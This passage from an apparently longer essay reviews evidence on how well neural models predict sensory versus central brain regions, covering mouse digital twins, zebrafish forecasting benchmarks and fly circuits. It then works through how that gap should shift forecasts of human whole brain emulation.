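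*Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (Wang, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) used recordings of about 135,000 neurons in 14 mice that watched videos while free to run on a treadmill. The researchers trained the model's core, the part shared across mice, on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight of the mice, covering about 66,000 neurons. Besides the video, the model received the mouse's eye position, pupil size and running speed. For each new mouse, the researchers kept the core unchanged and fitted only the remaining parts.

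The accuracy scores are correlations corrected for noise. With less than 30 minutes of recordings from a new mouse, the median score across neurons was above 0.65, which is about 42 per cent of the explainable variance. Models trained from scratch on one mouse needed more than an hour to do as well. The twins also predicted responses to kinds of stimulus they had not been trained on, such as drifting striped patches, flashing dots and still photographs. For the striped patches, 16 minutes of recordings from a new mouse watching ordinary video was enough for a score above 0.55.

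The twins' neurons had much the same preferences as the real ones. The researchers measured which angle of line each neuron responded to most strongly, first in the mouse and then in its twin. Among the 11 per cent of neurons with the strongest preferences, the median difference was only 4 degrees. An experimenter can therefore try out thousands of images on a twin and save the mouse's limited time for the most promising ones.

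Wang and colleagues also made a twin of the mouse studied in a separate project called MICrONS. That project recorded more than 70,000 neurons in a cubic millimetre of visual cortex and then mapped the same tissue with an electron microscope. In the twin, each neuron has a "functional barcode" of 512 numbers that represent which visual features drive it. Using only the barcodes, a simple classifier identified which of four visual areas a neuron came from 68 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent by chance. It identified which of 11 types a neuron belonged to 32 per cent of the time, against 9 per cent by chance.

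The barcodes also contain information about wiring. In a companion paper, *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* (2025), Ding, Fahey and colleagues used them to predict synapses between neurons more accurately than physical closeness alone would allow. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026) reports that, in the same data, neurons that receive a connection tend to tolerate more variation in an image than the neurons that send it.

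These results suggest that structure and function are closely related in the cortex, as Schons's plan for large brains requires. But Wang and colleagues mostly predicted anatomy from activity, whereas anyone emulating a dead, scanned brain would have to predict activity from anatomy. The twin contains none of the MICrONS wiring.

### Inside the twins

A digital twin could still have learned to process images the way the brain does without being given the wiring. In *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) checked this by examining the units inside Wang and colleagues' model as if they were recording from an animal. The middle stage, which keeps track of events over time, behaved most like the mouse's visual cortex. The early stages looked quite unlike a retina and contained many units that responded strongly to everything, which real retinas don't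 have. The final stage relied for its accuracy on many specialised features rather than a biologically plausible mechanism. Bertram and colleagues call the model only a "partial digital twin".

Two twins can make equally good predictions and still work differently. Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, trained eight network designs on the same recordings from freely moving mice. Two of the designs predicted the neurons about equally well, with correlations of 0.527 and 0.533. But the researchers could read the angle of a striped pattern from one network's internal activity 78 per cent of the time, and from the other's 61 per cent of the time. At most one of these networks can represent angles as the mouse does, and their prediction scores don't show which. Zanichelli and colleagues note that recordings of undisturbed activity often cannot determine a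 model's settings, and recommend experiments that switch neurons on and off.

By the definitions used for emulation, these twins are simulations. They are very good for some purposes, although their accuracy varies between brain areas. In mice, Wang and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between the primary visual cortex (V1), where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, and the neighbouring areas they tested. But in monkeys, *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) reports twins that passed a modest accuracy threshold, a correlation of 0.4 with the averaged response, for 84 per cent of neurons in V1 but only 52 per cent in V4, an area several steps further along the visual pathway.

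*OmniMouse* (Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues, 2026), the largest successor to Wang and colleagues' model, was trained on far more data, with recordings of more than 2.3 million neurons from 73 mice. It can predict neural activity from video, the activity of other neurons, or both. It beat the winning entries on all but one track of two public competitions and equalled the winner on that one. Making the model larger stopped helping at about 80 million parameters, far fewer than a modern language model has. Adding recordings continued to help, so at this scale a lack of recordings limits progress more than a lack of computing power.

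Willeke and colleagues also tested how well OmniMouse forecasts neural activity. This test is more relevant than most because an emulation has to repeatedly work out a brain's next state from its present one. Given one second of neural activity and no video, the model predicted the next second with a correlation of 0.25, or roughly 6 per cent of the variance. With the video as well, the correlation rose to 0.34. These scores look worse than Wang and colleagues' partly because the test is harder, as it uses single showings with no correction for noise. The recordings also cover only a small sample of the brain, and unrecorded neurons influence the ones the model has to predict.

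A wiring map would show where some of those unseen influences come from, and MICrONS is the obvious place to try the fly researchers' method on a mammal. But *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, the project's overview, says that the map still needs extensive proofreading. The recordings are also too slow to show single spikes across tens of thousands of neurons. Many of the signals that reach a cubic millimetre of cortex come from outside it, along fibres that researchers can trace only to the edge of the block.

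## How models fare beyond the senses

Most of the human brain lies outside the early sensory areas, so an emulation would also need working models of the central regions, such as those that store memories, track position and choose actions. Models of these regions often do worse than models of the visual system, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the test. The clearest successes so far are models of two small circuits in the fly.

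### Why central regions may be harder

Researchers can control every input to a retina in a dish, but not to the hippocampus, whose input comes from other neurons. The visual cortex is an intermediate case because it receives signals from both the eyes and the rest of the brain. Uncontrolled input is a bigger problem for a model of one region than for a complete emulation, which would calculate every region's input itself. In an emulation, however, an error in one region would become a faulty input to the next.

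Loops can make such errors grow. Signals in the retina mostly travel one way, whereas many central neurons send signals that eventually come back to them. Suppose a model adds a small error e at every step, and the circuit multiplies whatever error it already has by a:

E(t+1) = a × E(t) + e

If a is 0.9, the total error levels off at ten times e. After 50 steps, it reaches 50 times e if a is 1, and more than 1,000 times e if a is 1.1. Sensory areas contain loops too, so their wiring differs from that of central regions only in degree. But strong enough loops can produce a different kind of behaviour, in which a circuit stays active without any input. This may be how a brain keeps a phone number in mind.

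Hidden states such as hunger, tiredness and arousal also change how neurons respond, including neurons in the senses. In a starved fly, for example, a neuropeptide strengthens the signals that some smell neurons send into the brain. Central regions probably depend on such states more than sensory regions do, but again the difference is one of degree.

Many of these states act through neuromodulation, chemical signalling that changes how whole groups of neurons respond. Researchers have known for decades how the cluster of about 30 neurons that controls a crab's stomach is wired, yet different neuromodulators make the same neurons produce different rhythms. Neuromodulation also occurs in the retina, where dopamine changes the electrical coupling between some cells as the light changes. Zanichelli and colleagues note that most brain models still leave neuromodulation out. It is also difficult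 to measure, because recordings of neuromodulators and neuropeptides cover only a small part of what happens in a brain.

The last difference is plasticity, which a model of a memory region must include to reproduce the region's main function. Experience also changes the visual cortex, though to a lesser degree and especially early in life. If a kitten grows up with one eye closed, for example, few neurons in its visual cortex will respond to that eye. But a model of an adult's visual cortex can ignore plasticity and still predict responses for the length of an experiment.

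### Accuracy from one brain area to the next

Within the mouse's visual system, models do about as well in higher areas as in early ones. Wang, Fahey and colleagues found no significant drop in their digital twins. In 2023, *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system* reported models that reached 90 per cent of "inter-animal consistency" across the mouse's visual areas, meaning that they predicted the activity of a mouse's neurons almost as well as recordings from other mice did. An earlier model, designed with primates in mind, had reached 56 per cent. The best models were comparatively shallow networks, which suggests that a mouse's higher visual areas are only a few processing steps from the eye. In monkeys, whose visual system has more stages, accuracy falls along the pathway.

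*SpikeProphecy* (Minnick, Geng and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of models beyond vision. It compares seven kinds of neural network using recordings of 27,212 neurons from ten mice doing a visual task. Each network was trained to predict, from half a second of spikes, how many spikes each neuron would fire in the next 50 milliseconds, with no information about what the mouse saw or did.

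The best network's average correlation was highest in the motor cortex (0.175) and lower in sensory cortex (0.156), frontal and association areas (0.153), hippocampal areas (0.130) and the basal ganglia, which help to select actions (0.121). Even the highest correlation accounts for only 3 per cent of the variance, partly because spike counts over such short periods are very noisy. For one recording session, the researchers estimated a ceiling of about 0.17. The network was much better at predicting the combined activity of all the recorded neurons, with a correlation of 0.76.

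The regions ranked in much the same order for all seven networks once the researchers allowed for differences in firing. But a neuron's firing rate and regularity explained 25.7 per cent of the variation in predictability between neurons, and its region explained only another 1.8 percentage points. Minnick and colleagues suggest that the hippocampus scored poorly because its activity unfolds over longer periods than the half-second the networks were given. If so, giving them a longer stretch of recording might close some of the gap.

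Visual areas have a much larger lead in how closely their neurons follow a stimulus. In *Mega-scale movie-fields in the mouse visuo-hippocampal network*, Purandare and Mehta (2023) analysed recordings from mice that repeatedly watched a 30-second clip of the film *Touch of Evil*. They counted a neuron as tuned if it reliably fired more during particular parts of the clip.

| Region | Correlation when forecasting 50 ms ahead (Minnick and colleagues) | Neurons tuned to the film (Purandare and Mehta) |
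|---|---|---|
| Motor cortex | 0.175 | Not tested |
| Thalamus | 0.170 | 89% (visual part only) |
| Sensory cortex | 0.156 | 97% (visual areas only) |
| Hippocampal areas | 0.130 | 33% |

The tuned hippocampal neurons also responded for longer than the visual ones. A typical burst of extra firing lasted 2.8 seconds in CA1, one part of the hippocampus, compared with about 0.16 seconds in V1. When the mice saw the same frames in a scrambled order, the hippocampal tuning almost vanished, while the visual cortex stayed tuned. The hippocampus seems to respond to the sequence of events, so a model that receives only the latest image will miss most of what drives it. *Adaptive Decoding via Hierarchical Neural Information Gradients in Mouse Visual Tasks* (2025) reports a consistent result from using neural activity to identify which still picture a mouse was looking at. Predictions were best from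 the visual cortex, followed by the thalamus and midbrain, and no better than chance from the hippocampus.

Even when an animal has to act on what it sees, the stimulus directly controls few of its neurons. In *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues (2025) recorded from 279 brain areas in 139 mice. Each mouse turned a wheel to move an image from the left or right of a screen to the centre. In the first tenth of a second after the image appeared, only 0.5 per cent of neurons distinguished left from right after the researchers controlled for the mouse's choice and other factors. Even in the visual cortex, the share was at most about 10 per cent, possibly because many neurons there respond to other parts of the screen. Signals related to movement and reward appeared almost everywhere.

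Wang, Kurgyis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-wide analysis reveals movement encoding structured across and within brain areas*, predicted neural activity in mice from videos of their faces and paws. One method explained 17.6 per cent of the variance in the medulla, which helps to control the mouth and face, and 10.4 per cent in the midbrain. Predictions were generally more accurate in areas closer to the senses or the muscles, which is consistent with central regions being harder to predict. But a more flexible network, trained directly on the video, explained 76 per cent more variance on average than the first method. Some activity that looks unpredictable with one model can therefore be predicted with another.

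The effect of movement also differs between species. *Activity in primate visual cortex is minimally driven by spontaneous movements* found that a monkey's fidgeting had little effect on its visual cortex when the researchers controlled what reached its eyes. Results from mice may therefore exaggerate how much information about the body a model of human vision needs.

*Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity* (2025) also offers evidence that hippocampal neurons are no more erratic than visual ones. Its models explained 91 per cent of a neuron's variability, in both the hippocampus and the mouse visual cortex, from the activity of other recorded neurons. That is encouraging, but the models were given the other neurons' real activity, whereas an emulation would have to calculate it. The result also depends on which neurons a model is given and how researchers score it. Given the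 activity of 256 other neurons, Willeke and colleagues' model of the visual cortex reached a correlation of only 0.29, or 0.37 if it also received the video.

### Forecasting a whole fish brain

Unrecorded neurons limit forecasts in mice, but researchers can record almost the whole brain of a larval zebrafish. *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) is a public forecasting test built from a two-hour recording of 71,721 neurons in one fish. The fish could move its tail but not its head, and its attempts to swim changed the moving patterns it saw.

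The microscope imaged the brain about every 0.9 seconds. A model receives either the last four images, which cover just under four seconds, or the last 256, which cover about four minutes. It then predicts every neuron's activity over the next 32 images, or roughly 29 seconds. Its score is the average size of its errors. Lueckmann and colleagues compared the models with two simple rules. The first predicts that each neuron will stay at its recent average activity, and the second predicts that it will repeat its average response to earlier showings of the same stimulus.

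The models mostly beat both rules, but those with only four seconds of history had lost much of their lead by the end of the forecast. At 29 seconds, just 53 of 120 runs beat the stimulus average. Models with four minutes of history did better at that point. A model can therefore beat a simple average at forecasting a fish's brain activity for about half a minute. Nobody knows how much better a perfect model would do, because some of the brain's activity is random.

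With the longer history, one of the simplest models, which predicted each neuron only from that neuron's own past, did about as well as the most complex. In an emulation, neurons have to act on one another through their connections. These forecasts can therefore be fairly accurate while capturing little of what an emulation has to reproduce.

Errors also tended to cluster in the pallium, a part of the fish's brain that probably corresponds to the mammalian hippocampus and is likely involved in memory. That matches the poor hippocampal scores in mice. However, Lueckmann and colleagues noticed the pattern by looking at maps of the errors, and more active areas can have larger errors simply because they have more activity to predict.

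AI systems have since improved on some of these models. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) describes a system whose forecasting program beat all the original models except when predicting one step ahead. The system also wrote a hybrid model that learned how neurons influence one another instead of using a real wiring map. This model was competitive with the simpler models but no better than the best video-based one. *Aster* (February 2026) reported that another AI system had matched the best human-designed model's one-step error, 0.0182, with 190 times less computing.

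A longer forecast must use its own predictions as input, and loops could then cause errors to explode. *A Sensing Whole Brain Zebrafish Foundation Model for Neuron Dynamics and Behavior* (2025) tested this with a model that received only four seconds of activity at a time. Its errors grew more slowly than the length of the forecast, and its simulated activity neither died away nor ran out of control. This is encouraging for emulation, but a stable model can still drift towards bland, average activity. Lueckmann and colleagues warn that the average error is a poor guide to whether predicted activity looks like a real brain's.

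A better test should soon be possible. Specialists are proofreading an electron-microscope scan of the same fish's brain, which will let modellers add that fish's wiring to the forecasts. If the wiring makes the forecasts much more accurate, especially in the pallium, that would be strong evidence that a scan captures what matters in central regions too.

### The fly's compass

The best counterexample to the idea that central regions are too difficult began as a theory about rats. Some neurons in a rat's brain fire only when its head points in a particular direction. In the 1990s theorists proposed that such neurons behave as if they formed a ring, with one position for each direction. A typical version of the model is

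τ dr_i/dt = −r_i + φ(Σ_j w(θ_i − θ_j) × r_j + I_i)

Here r_i is the firing rate of the neuron that prefers direction θ_i, I_i is its input from outside the ring, τ sets how quickly it responds, and φ keeps the rate from falling below zero. The connection strength w is positive between neurons with similar preferred directions, which excite each other, and negative between those with very different ones, which inhibit each other. This leaves a single bump of activity that marks the animal's heading. The theorists added two more groups of neurons, one to push the bump clockwise and one to push it anticlockwise when the animal turns.

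In 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman found such a bump in the fly, in a doughnut-shaped structure near the middle of the brain. It moved around the structure as the fly turned, even in the dark. Two years later, Jayaraman's group used light to create a second bump. The original one disappeared and the new one persisted, as the model predicts. Researchers also found the neurons that move the bump. They carry signals from one position on the ring to a neighbouring one, in the direction the bump has to move. Connectomes later confirmed this arrangement in detail. Theorists had proposed such a circuit for rats about twenty years before it was found in the fly.

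The wiring map alone is not enough to complete the model, though. The heading must stay fixed while the fly stands still, which corresponds to a = 1 in the error formula above. If the connections are slightly too weak, the bump fades, and if they are uneven, it drifts towards certain directions. In 2024 Marcella Noorman and colleagues showed that even a ring of very few neurons can hold any heading accurately, but only if its connections are precisely tuned. Synapse counts are too rough for that. Modellers can instead adjust the connection strengths until the compass works, much as Lappalainen and colleagues trained their model of the fly's visual system on a task.

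The compass also learns. In 2019 two teams showed that connections from visual neurons to the ring change as a fly gets used to its surroundings. These changes link the landmarks the fly sees to its sense of direction. A model with fixed synapses could still follow turns in the dark, but it couldn't learn the landmarks of a new place.

### The fly's learning centre

The fly's mushroom body is even better evidence, because its main function is learning. It has about 2,000 Kenyon cells on each side of the brain. Each cell receives signals from around seven smell channels, in a largely random combination, and any one odour activates only a small share of the cells. The Kenyon cells connect to a few dozen output neurons, which steer the fly towards or away from an odour.

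Dopamine neurons divide the area where these cells meet into 15 compartments. When a fly smells an odour and then gets an electric shock, dopamine reaches certain compartments, and the synapses from recently active Kenyon cells weaken there. In simplified form, the change in the synapse from Kenyon cell j to output neuron i is

Δw_ij = −η × K_j × D_i

where K_j is the Kenyon cell's recent activity, D_i is the amount of dopamine in the compartment and η is the speed of learning. If the output neuron normally encourages the fly to approach, weakening its input makes the fly avoid the odour next time. In 2015 Toshihide Hige and colleagues confirmed the main effect by pairing an odour with artificial activation of dopamine neurons. The output neuron's response to that odour then fell sharply.

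The real rule is more complicated, because the synapse can strengthen instead if the dopamine arrives before the odour, and some compartments learn quickly while others hold memories for longer. Even so, researchers have a wiring map and a learning rule for the same small circuit, and behaviour to test them against. A generic emulation with any suitable random wiring could learn about odours as flies do, but an emulation that held a particular fly's memories would need that fly's connections.

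Several things made these two circuits easier to understand than most. A heading is a single number, and the compass looks like a ring under the microscope. The mushroom body separates its learning signals into visible compartments. Fly researchers can use genetic tools to switch individual cell types on and off. They also had theories to guide them, since the mushroom body resembles designs that David Marr and James Albus had proposed around 1970 for the cerebellum, a region that helps mammals learn movements. Nobody has comparable theories for most of the fly's central brain, let alone for the human frontal cortex.

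Central circuits in mammals can follow a simple design too, as they do in insects. Mammals have grid cells, which help track position by firing at regularly spaced places. Models had predicted that the cells' combined activity would behave like a point moving around the surface of a doughnut, and in 2022 recordings from rats showed that it does. However, nobody has yet mapped the wiring of that circuit.

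### The rules for learning

In 1953, surgeons removed most of the hippocampus from both sides of Henry Molaison's brain. He could still hold a conversation and remembered much of his early life, but he formed almost no new memories of events. A human emulation with fixed synapses would be worse off, because it could not learn new skills through practice, as Molaison could. Ongoing neural activity might let it follow a conversation for a while, but it could not hold down a job, which Hanson's ems must do.

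To fix this, modellers need plasticity rules, equations that say how each type of synapse changes after a given pattern of activity. Under one well-known rule, a synapse strengthens if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weakens if the order is reversed. Both effects depend on timing differences of tens of milliseconds. In 2017, researchers reported a different rule in the mouse hippocampus, where a single long electrical event in a neuron can strengthen inputs active several seconds before or after it. Neuroscientists found this important rule only recently, in one of the most studied parts of the brain, so they have probably missed others.

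These rules are hard to measure because the best maps of synapses come from dead tissue, so they cannot show how a synapse changes with experience. Researchers can follow some synapses in a living mouse for weeks under a microscope, but they cannot see all the synapses in a circuit or most of the molecules that control them.

The 2026 LessWrong analysis treats plasticity rules, which govern how neurons change over hours and days, as the critical uncertainty in brain emulation. It describes the rules for how a neuron responds from moment to moment as fairly well understood. Plasticity rules depend on genes, hormones, sleep and proteins, which most models leave out. They also seem easy to disrupt. Some tranquillisers, for example, can stop a person from forming new memories while leaving them able to talk. An emulation with slightly wrong plasticity rules might therefore seem normal at first,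 then slowly diverge from the original person, as somebody might change after years on a strong drug.

The rules may, however, be few and hold across many brains. Even according to the LessWrong analysis, researchers should need to discover them only about once, because most differences between people probably lie in their wiring. Evolution also seems to have reused the machinery across species. Genes that researchers first found in forgetful flies belong to a chemical pathway that also supports memory in sea slugs and mice.

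The mushroom body gives some support to both sides. The same basic rule works in many compartments, but the speed of learning and how long the memory lasts vary. If mammals are similar, researchers will need only a few equations but many settings. Atlases of the mouse brain distinguish about 5,000 types of cell, which gives 25 million possible pairings of sender and receiver. Most of those pairings don't exist, and many that do probably share the same settings, but nobody knows how much this would reduce the number of settings needed. The LessWrong analysis roughly estimates that a million measurements on neurons grown in dishes would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million measurements $5–10 billion. The rules could therefore be a manageable expense or one of the largest parts of the project, depending on how much different synapses have in common.

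Small animals offer the best way to find out, and transparent ones avoid part of the imaging problem. In 2022 William Dempsey and colleagues labelled synapses in living zebrafish larvae and imaged the same fish before and after teaching them to associate a light with unpleasant heat. In the fish that learned, one part of the pallium gained synapses and another part lost them. Fish that failed to learn showed no such pattern. The researchers found where synapses changed, but not the rule that determines which ones appear or disappear. To test a proposed rule, researchers could apply it to a model of an untrained fish, train the model on the same task, and check whether it predicts both the new synapses and the new behaviour.

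## Should the gap lengthen the estimate?

Models of the hippocampus and other central regions often do worse than models of the eye. How many years this gap should add to a forecast of human emulation depends on how the forecast was made. A forecaster who assumed that modelling the rest of the brain would progress as fast as modelling the senses should add a lot. One who forecast scanning, computing and cell models separately should usually add less, and one who already allowed for the gap should add nothing.

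### Scaling up from the eye

The roboticist Hans Moravec made the best-known calculation that starts from a sense organ. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, compared the retina with the programs that let robots see:

1. Each of the million fibres in the optic nerve signals edges or movement in its own patch of the image, and the retina processes about ten images a second. That makes ten million detections a second.
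2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes 10^9 instructions a second.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. If the rest of it does as much computing for its size, matching the whole brain takes 10^14 instructions a second.

*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) predicted that cheap machines would be powerful enough to match the brain in the 2020s. This was about right, since a top gaming graphics card now performs roughly 10^14 arithmetic operations a second, although these are not quite the same as the instructions the paper used to measure computing power.

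The prediction covered only hardware. Moravec had a working program to compare with the biology of the retina, but nobody had one for the hippocampus, and he acknowledged on the website Edge that most of the brain "remains mysterious". Multiplying the retina program's computing power by 100,000 gives the power that the missing programs would need if they were equally efficient, but not the date when anybody could write them.

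Moravec did not intend the figure for emulation, either. It works out at 1,000 instructions a second per neuron, which he thought was probably too few to simulate a real one. He meant it for efficient programs that imitate what a thousand neurons do together.

Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided chess and image analysis because those fields needed so much computing power. They had instead chosen problems where they thought programs lacked knowledge, and faster computers might not help with those. Moravec replied that computing power was still the "pacing factor" for AI.

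Hanson's later method for predicting when ems will arrive has the same limit. In his post on Overcoming Bias, the method applies "once we understand brain cells well", but he doesn't estimate when that will be.

Sandberg, who commented on the paper alongside Hanson, doubted that the retina was representative of the brain. The retina is a highly optimised and fairly uniform sheet of cells, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. Moravec agreed that the retina was "untypical" and said he would have used another structure if he had had a convincing program to compare it with.

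Even the hardware estimate depends on what one scales by. In the 1980s Moravec scaled by the number of neurons instead of volume and got 10^13, as he recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution*. With 86 billion neurons in the brain and his figure of 100 million in the retina, that method gives just under 10^12. Sandberg separately estimated 10^16 from the signals that pass between columns of cells in the cortex.

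The highest of these figures is about 10,000 times the lowest. Moravec assumed that the cost of computing halved every year, and at that rate a factor of 10,000 takes about 13 years to make up. An error about computing power therefore shifts the date by a limited amount as long as computers keep improving, but nobody has a comparable rate for the growth of knowledge about neurons.

### Scaling up from the ear

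The inventor Ray Kurzweil went further and used a model of hearing to help forecast a model of the whole brain. In *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), he described software by the engineer Lloyd Watts that modelled about fifteen regions of the human auditory system. The software could pick out one voice from a particular place, and it performed very similarly to people on hearing tests. Kurzweil said that the brain has hundreds of regions, each with its own kinds of neuron and principles of operation. He nevertheless called it "conservative" to expect a detailed model of the whole brain within 25 years, or by 2027, but nobody is close to finishing one.

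Kurzweil's reasons included both progress in modelling hearing and his expectation that brain scanning would keep improving exponentially. Watts was more cautious, even about hearing alone. In *Commercializing Auditory Neuroscience*, Watts (2007) thought that a realistic model of the auditory pathway might be complete between 2015 and 2020, after a decade of work by a large team. If both men had been right, researchers would have had to model the rest of the brain in the following 7 to 12 years.

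Watts's company, Audience, soon narrowed its focus to removing background noise from phone calls. Watts explained that a commercial product had to differ from a brain in several ways. For example, neurons compute with spikes, and a brain never has to turn its results back into sound. The company could succeed without coming any closer to an emulation.

Kurzweil later used Watts's work to estimate computing needs too. He reasoned that locating sounds as well as a person does takes about 10^11 calculations a second, and that the regions responsible hold at least 0.1 per cent of the brain's neurons. The whole brain would therefore need about 10^14 calculations a second, the same as Moravec's figure. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because both men assumed that the unmodelled parts of the brain work at about the same rate as the modelled ones.

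The whole gap should lengthen an estimate obtained by this kind of scaling. Suppose the brain has 300 regions, and that Watts's fifteen took one team four years, from 1998 to 2002. Four such teams at the same pace would finish the other 285 in 19 years, by 2021. If each of those regions took three times as long, the teams would need 57 years and would finish in 2059. The numbers of regions and teams are invented, but the delay would be proportional to the extra difficulty with any other numbers too.

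### When several technologies must be ready

Hanson calculated his century differently. His date depends on scanners, computers and cell models all being ready, so a delay to cell models pushes it back only if they were already going to be last or the delay makes them last.

An invented example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose emulation needs both scanning and cell models. Scanning is equally likely to be ready in 2060 or 2100, and cell models are equally likely to be ready in 2050 or 2080, independently of scanning. If central regions turn out to be harder than expected, the dates for cell models become 2070 or 2120.

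| Scanning ready | Cell models ready, at first | Emulation arrives | Cell models ready, after the delay | Emulation arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2060 | 2050 | 2060 | 2070 | 2070 |
| 2060 | 2080 | 2080 | 2120 | 2120 |
| 2100 | 2050 | 2100 | 2070 | 2100 |
| 2100 | 2080 | 2100 | 2120 | 2120 |
| **Mean** | **2065** | **2085** | **2095** | **2102.5** |

On average, cell models arrive 30 years later, but this delays emulation by only 17.5 years. In the third row, the delay does not postpone emulation at all, because the scanners would not be ready until 2100 anyway.

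The delay cuts the chance of emulation by 2100 from 100 to 50 per cent, a larger change than the shift in the mean suggests. A forecast of "within roughly a century" is closer to a deadline than to a mean, so a modest delay in the average date can make the forecast much less likely to be right.

A short delay in cell modelling pushes back the expected date of emulation by the length of the delay multiplied by the chance that cell models come last. In Sandberg's 2014 model, neuroscience came last in 35 per cent of successful runs, or 51 per cent with older data on computing costs. If neuroscience took one more year, the mean date would move back by about four months in the main version and six with the older data. A long delay moves the date by more per year, because neuroscience comes last more often as the delay grows.

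Bad news about cell models should also make Sandberg's date later by more than it would have in 2014. Computing now looks much less likely to arrive last, so neuroscience is more likely to be the bottleneck.

The example also assumes that scanning and cell models are independent, which is only partly true. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* treats them as "largely independent" but notes that if each model neuron needs more parameters, the scan has to collect more information. With expansion microscopy, technicians can label four to six kinds of protein each time they image the tissue, and by repeating the staining they have so far managed up to about 20. If central neurons required 200 labels, technicians would have to image the same brain 33 to 50 times, and the cost would rise roughly in proportion.

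If this pushes both scanning dates in the example back by 20 years, to 2080 and 2120, the mean date for emulation becomes 2110, 25 years later than at first. A gap between the senses and the rest of the brain can therefore push emulation back further than the delay to cell models alone would suggest.

### Counting the gap twice

The neuroscientists surveyed in 2024 had memory in mind when they gave their dates, because Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues had just asked them how brains store long-term memories and whether an emulation could reproduce those of a particular animal. A model that reproduced the senses well but the hippocampus poorly would also soon fail the survey's test of behaviour. The median date of 2125 for a human therefore already includes the time needed to model central regions, and adding years for them would count that time twice.

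Respondents also seem to have allowed for the difficulty of working out what neurons do from their structure. They gave a median 40 per cent chance that an emulation could in theory reproduce an animal's memories if researchers had a map of its brain but recordings only from other members of its species. The median was 62 per cent if the recordings came from the animal itself.

New evidence about the gap should move such a forecast only as far as it comes as a surprise. Suppose that in 2024 somebody thought it 80 per cent likely that central regions would prove harder to model than the senses. This person expected emulation in 2130 if they did and in 2105 if they did not, for an average of

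0.8 × 2130 + 0.2 × 2105 = 2125

If later experiments have removed all doubt that central regions are harder, the forecaster should add five years, moving the date from 2125 to 2130. Adding the full 25-year difference would give 2150 and count 20 of those years twice, because the original date already included them.

The real respondents may have allowed too little for the gap. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues suggest that Shiu and colleagues' fly model may have made respondents more optimistic about what researchers can recover from structure alone. That model reproduced an instinct and held no memories. *Nature* published it on 2 October 2024, and the main invitations to the COSYNE researchers went out the next day. Nobody knows how many respondents extrapolated from that result to a human brain, but any who did made the same kind of inference as Kurzweil and should choose a later date.

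Memory specialists provide a rough check, because they should be more pessimistic than other neuroscientists if most neuroscientists underestimated the central regions. The engram researchers were slightly more pessimistic, giving a preserved brain a median 30 per cent chance of retaining decodable memories, compared with 50 per cent among the COSYNE researchers. But there were only 33 engram researchers, and the difference was not statistically significant. Across the survey, expertise made little difference to the answers.

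Schons's late-2040s date is harder to classify. He lists changes in wiring due to activity among the things any viable emulation must include, which suggests that he allowed time for learning. But *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* interprets the date as referring to a model with fixed synapses, and says that most such forecasts are for running a brain for a few seconds. On that interpretation, anyone who wants an emulation that can hold a job should add time for the rules of learning, which would not be double-counting.

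### Whether success with the senses carries over

A forecaster who thinks the gap matters still has to estimate how long it will delay cell models. That depends on whether what researchers learned from modelling the senses will help them model the rest of the brain.

There is a good argument that results from the retina will carry over to the cortex, because neurons throughout the brain use the same basic parts, such as ion channels and synapses. Even results from squid have carried over. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the spike, based on a squid nerve fibre, and modellers still use equations of that kind for cells in the human cortex.

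Low scores for central regions are also poor evidence about how hard their cells are to model, because even a perfect model of a hippocampal neuron would score badly without the inputs that researchers cannot record. Hanson's plan requires accurate models of cells, which might be about as hard to build for the hippocampus as for the eye.

The opposing argument is that researchers modelled the senses first because they were easy, which would make the early successes a biased sample. Suppose that of ten brain regions, the easiest takes one year to model, the next takes two, and so on up to ten, and researchers work in that order. After three years they have finished two regions, at an average of 1.5 years each. At that rate the other eight would take 12 years, but they actually take 52.

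The fly's compass and mushroom body, the clearest successes beyond the senses, are a biased sample for the same reason.

Moravec gave two reasons why the retina is convenient to study, and they have different consequences for a forecast. The first is that it sits at the edge of the brain. If that was the main advantage, central regions will become easier to study as tools improve. Scans of dead brains already reach every region equally well, although recordings from living brains do not. The second is that the retina's function is "straightforward compared with the brain's other mysteries", and better microscopes will not change that.

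Hanson could answer that emulators don't need to know a region's function, because they only copy its cells. But modellers currently often use a known function to fill in what a scan leaves out, as they did with motion detection in the fly. If nobody knows a region's function, they will need either many more measurements or a reliable way to predict a cell's behaviour from its structure, and Zanichelli and colleagues list the second as unsolved.

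The argument from shared parts is much stronger for how neurons respond than for how they learn, because researchers know less about plasticity and small molecular changes can disrupt it. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* notes that patients who have lost a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak, whereas changing a single amino acid in one enzyme measurably affects how people think. Models of the senses can mostly leave out plasticity, so their success is little help in estimating when researchers will know the rules for learning.

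Experiments on small animals could replace some of this guesswork. Zanichelli and colleagues call for combined data on single animals. With such data, modellers could use the visual neurons of one fish to learn how structure and molecules predict a cell's behaviour, then apply the same rules to its pallium, the region probably involved in memory. If the predictions were nearly as good there, forecasters would have little reason to expect the central regions to delay cell models. If they were much worse, researchers could count the extra measurements needed to fix them, and forecasters could convert that number into years added to the estimate.
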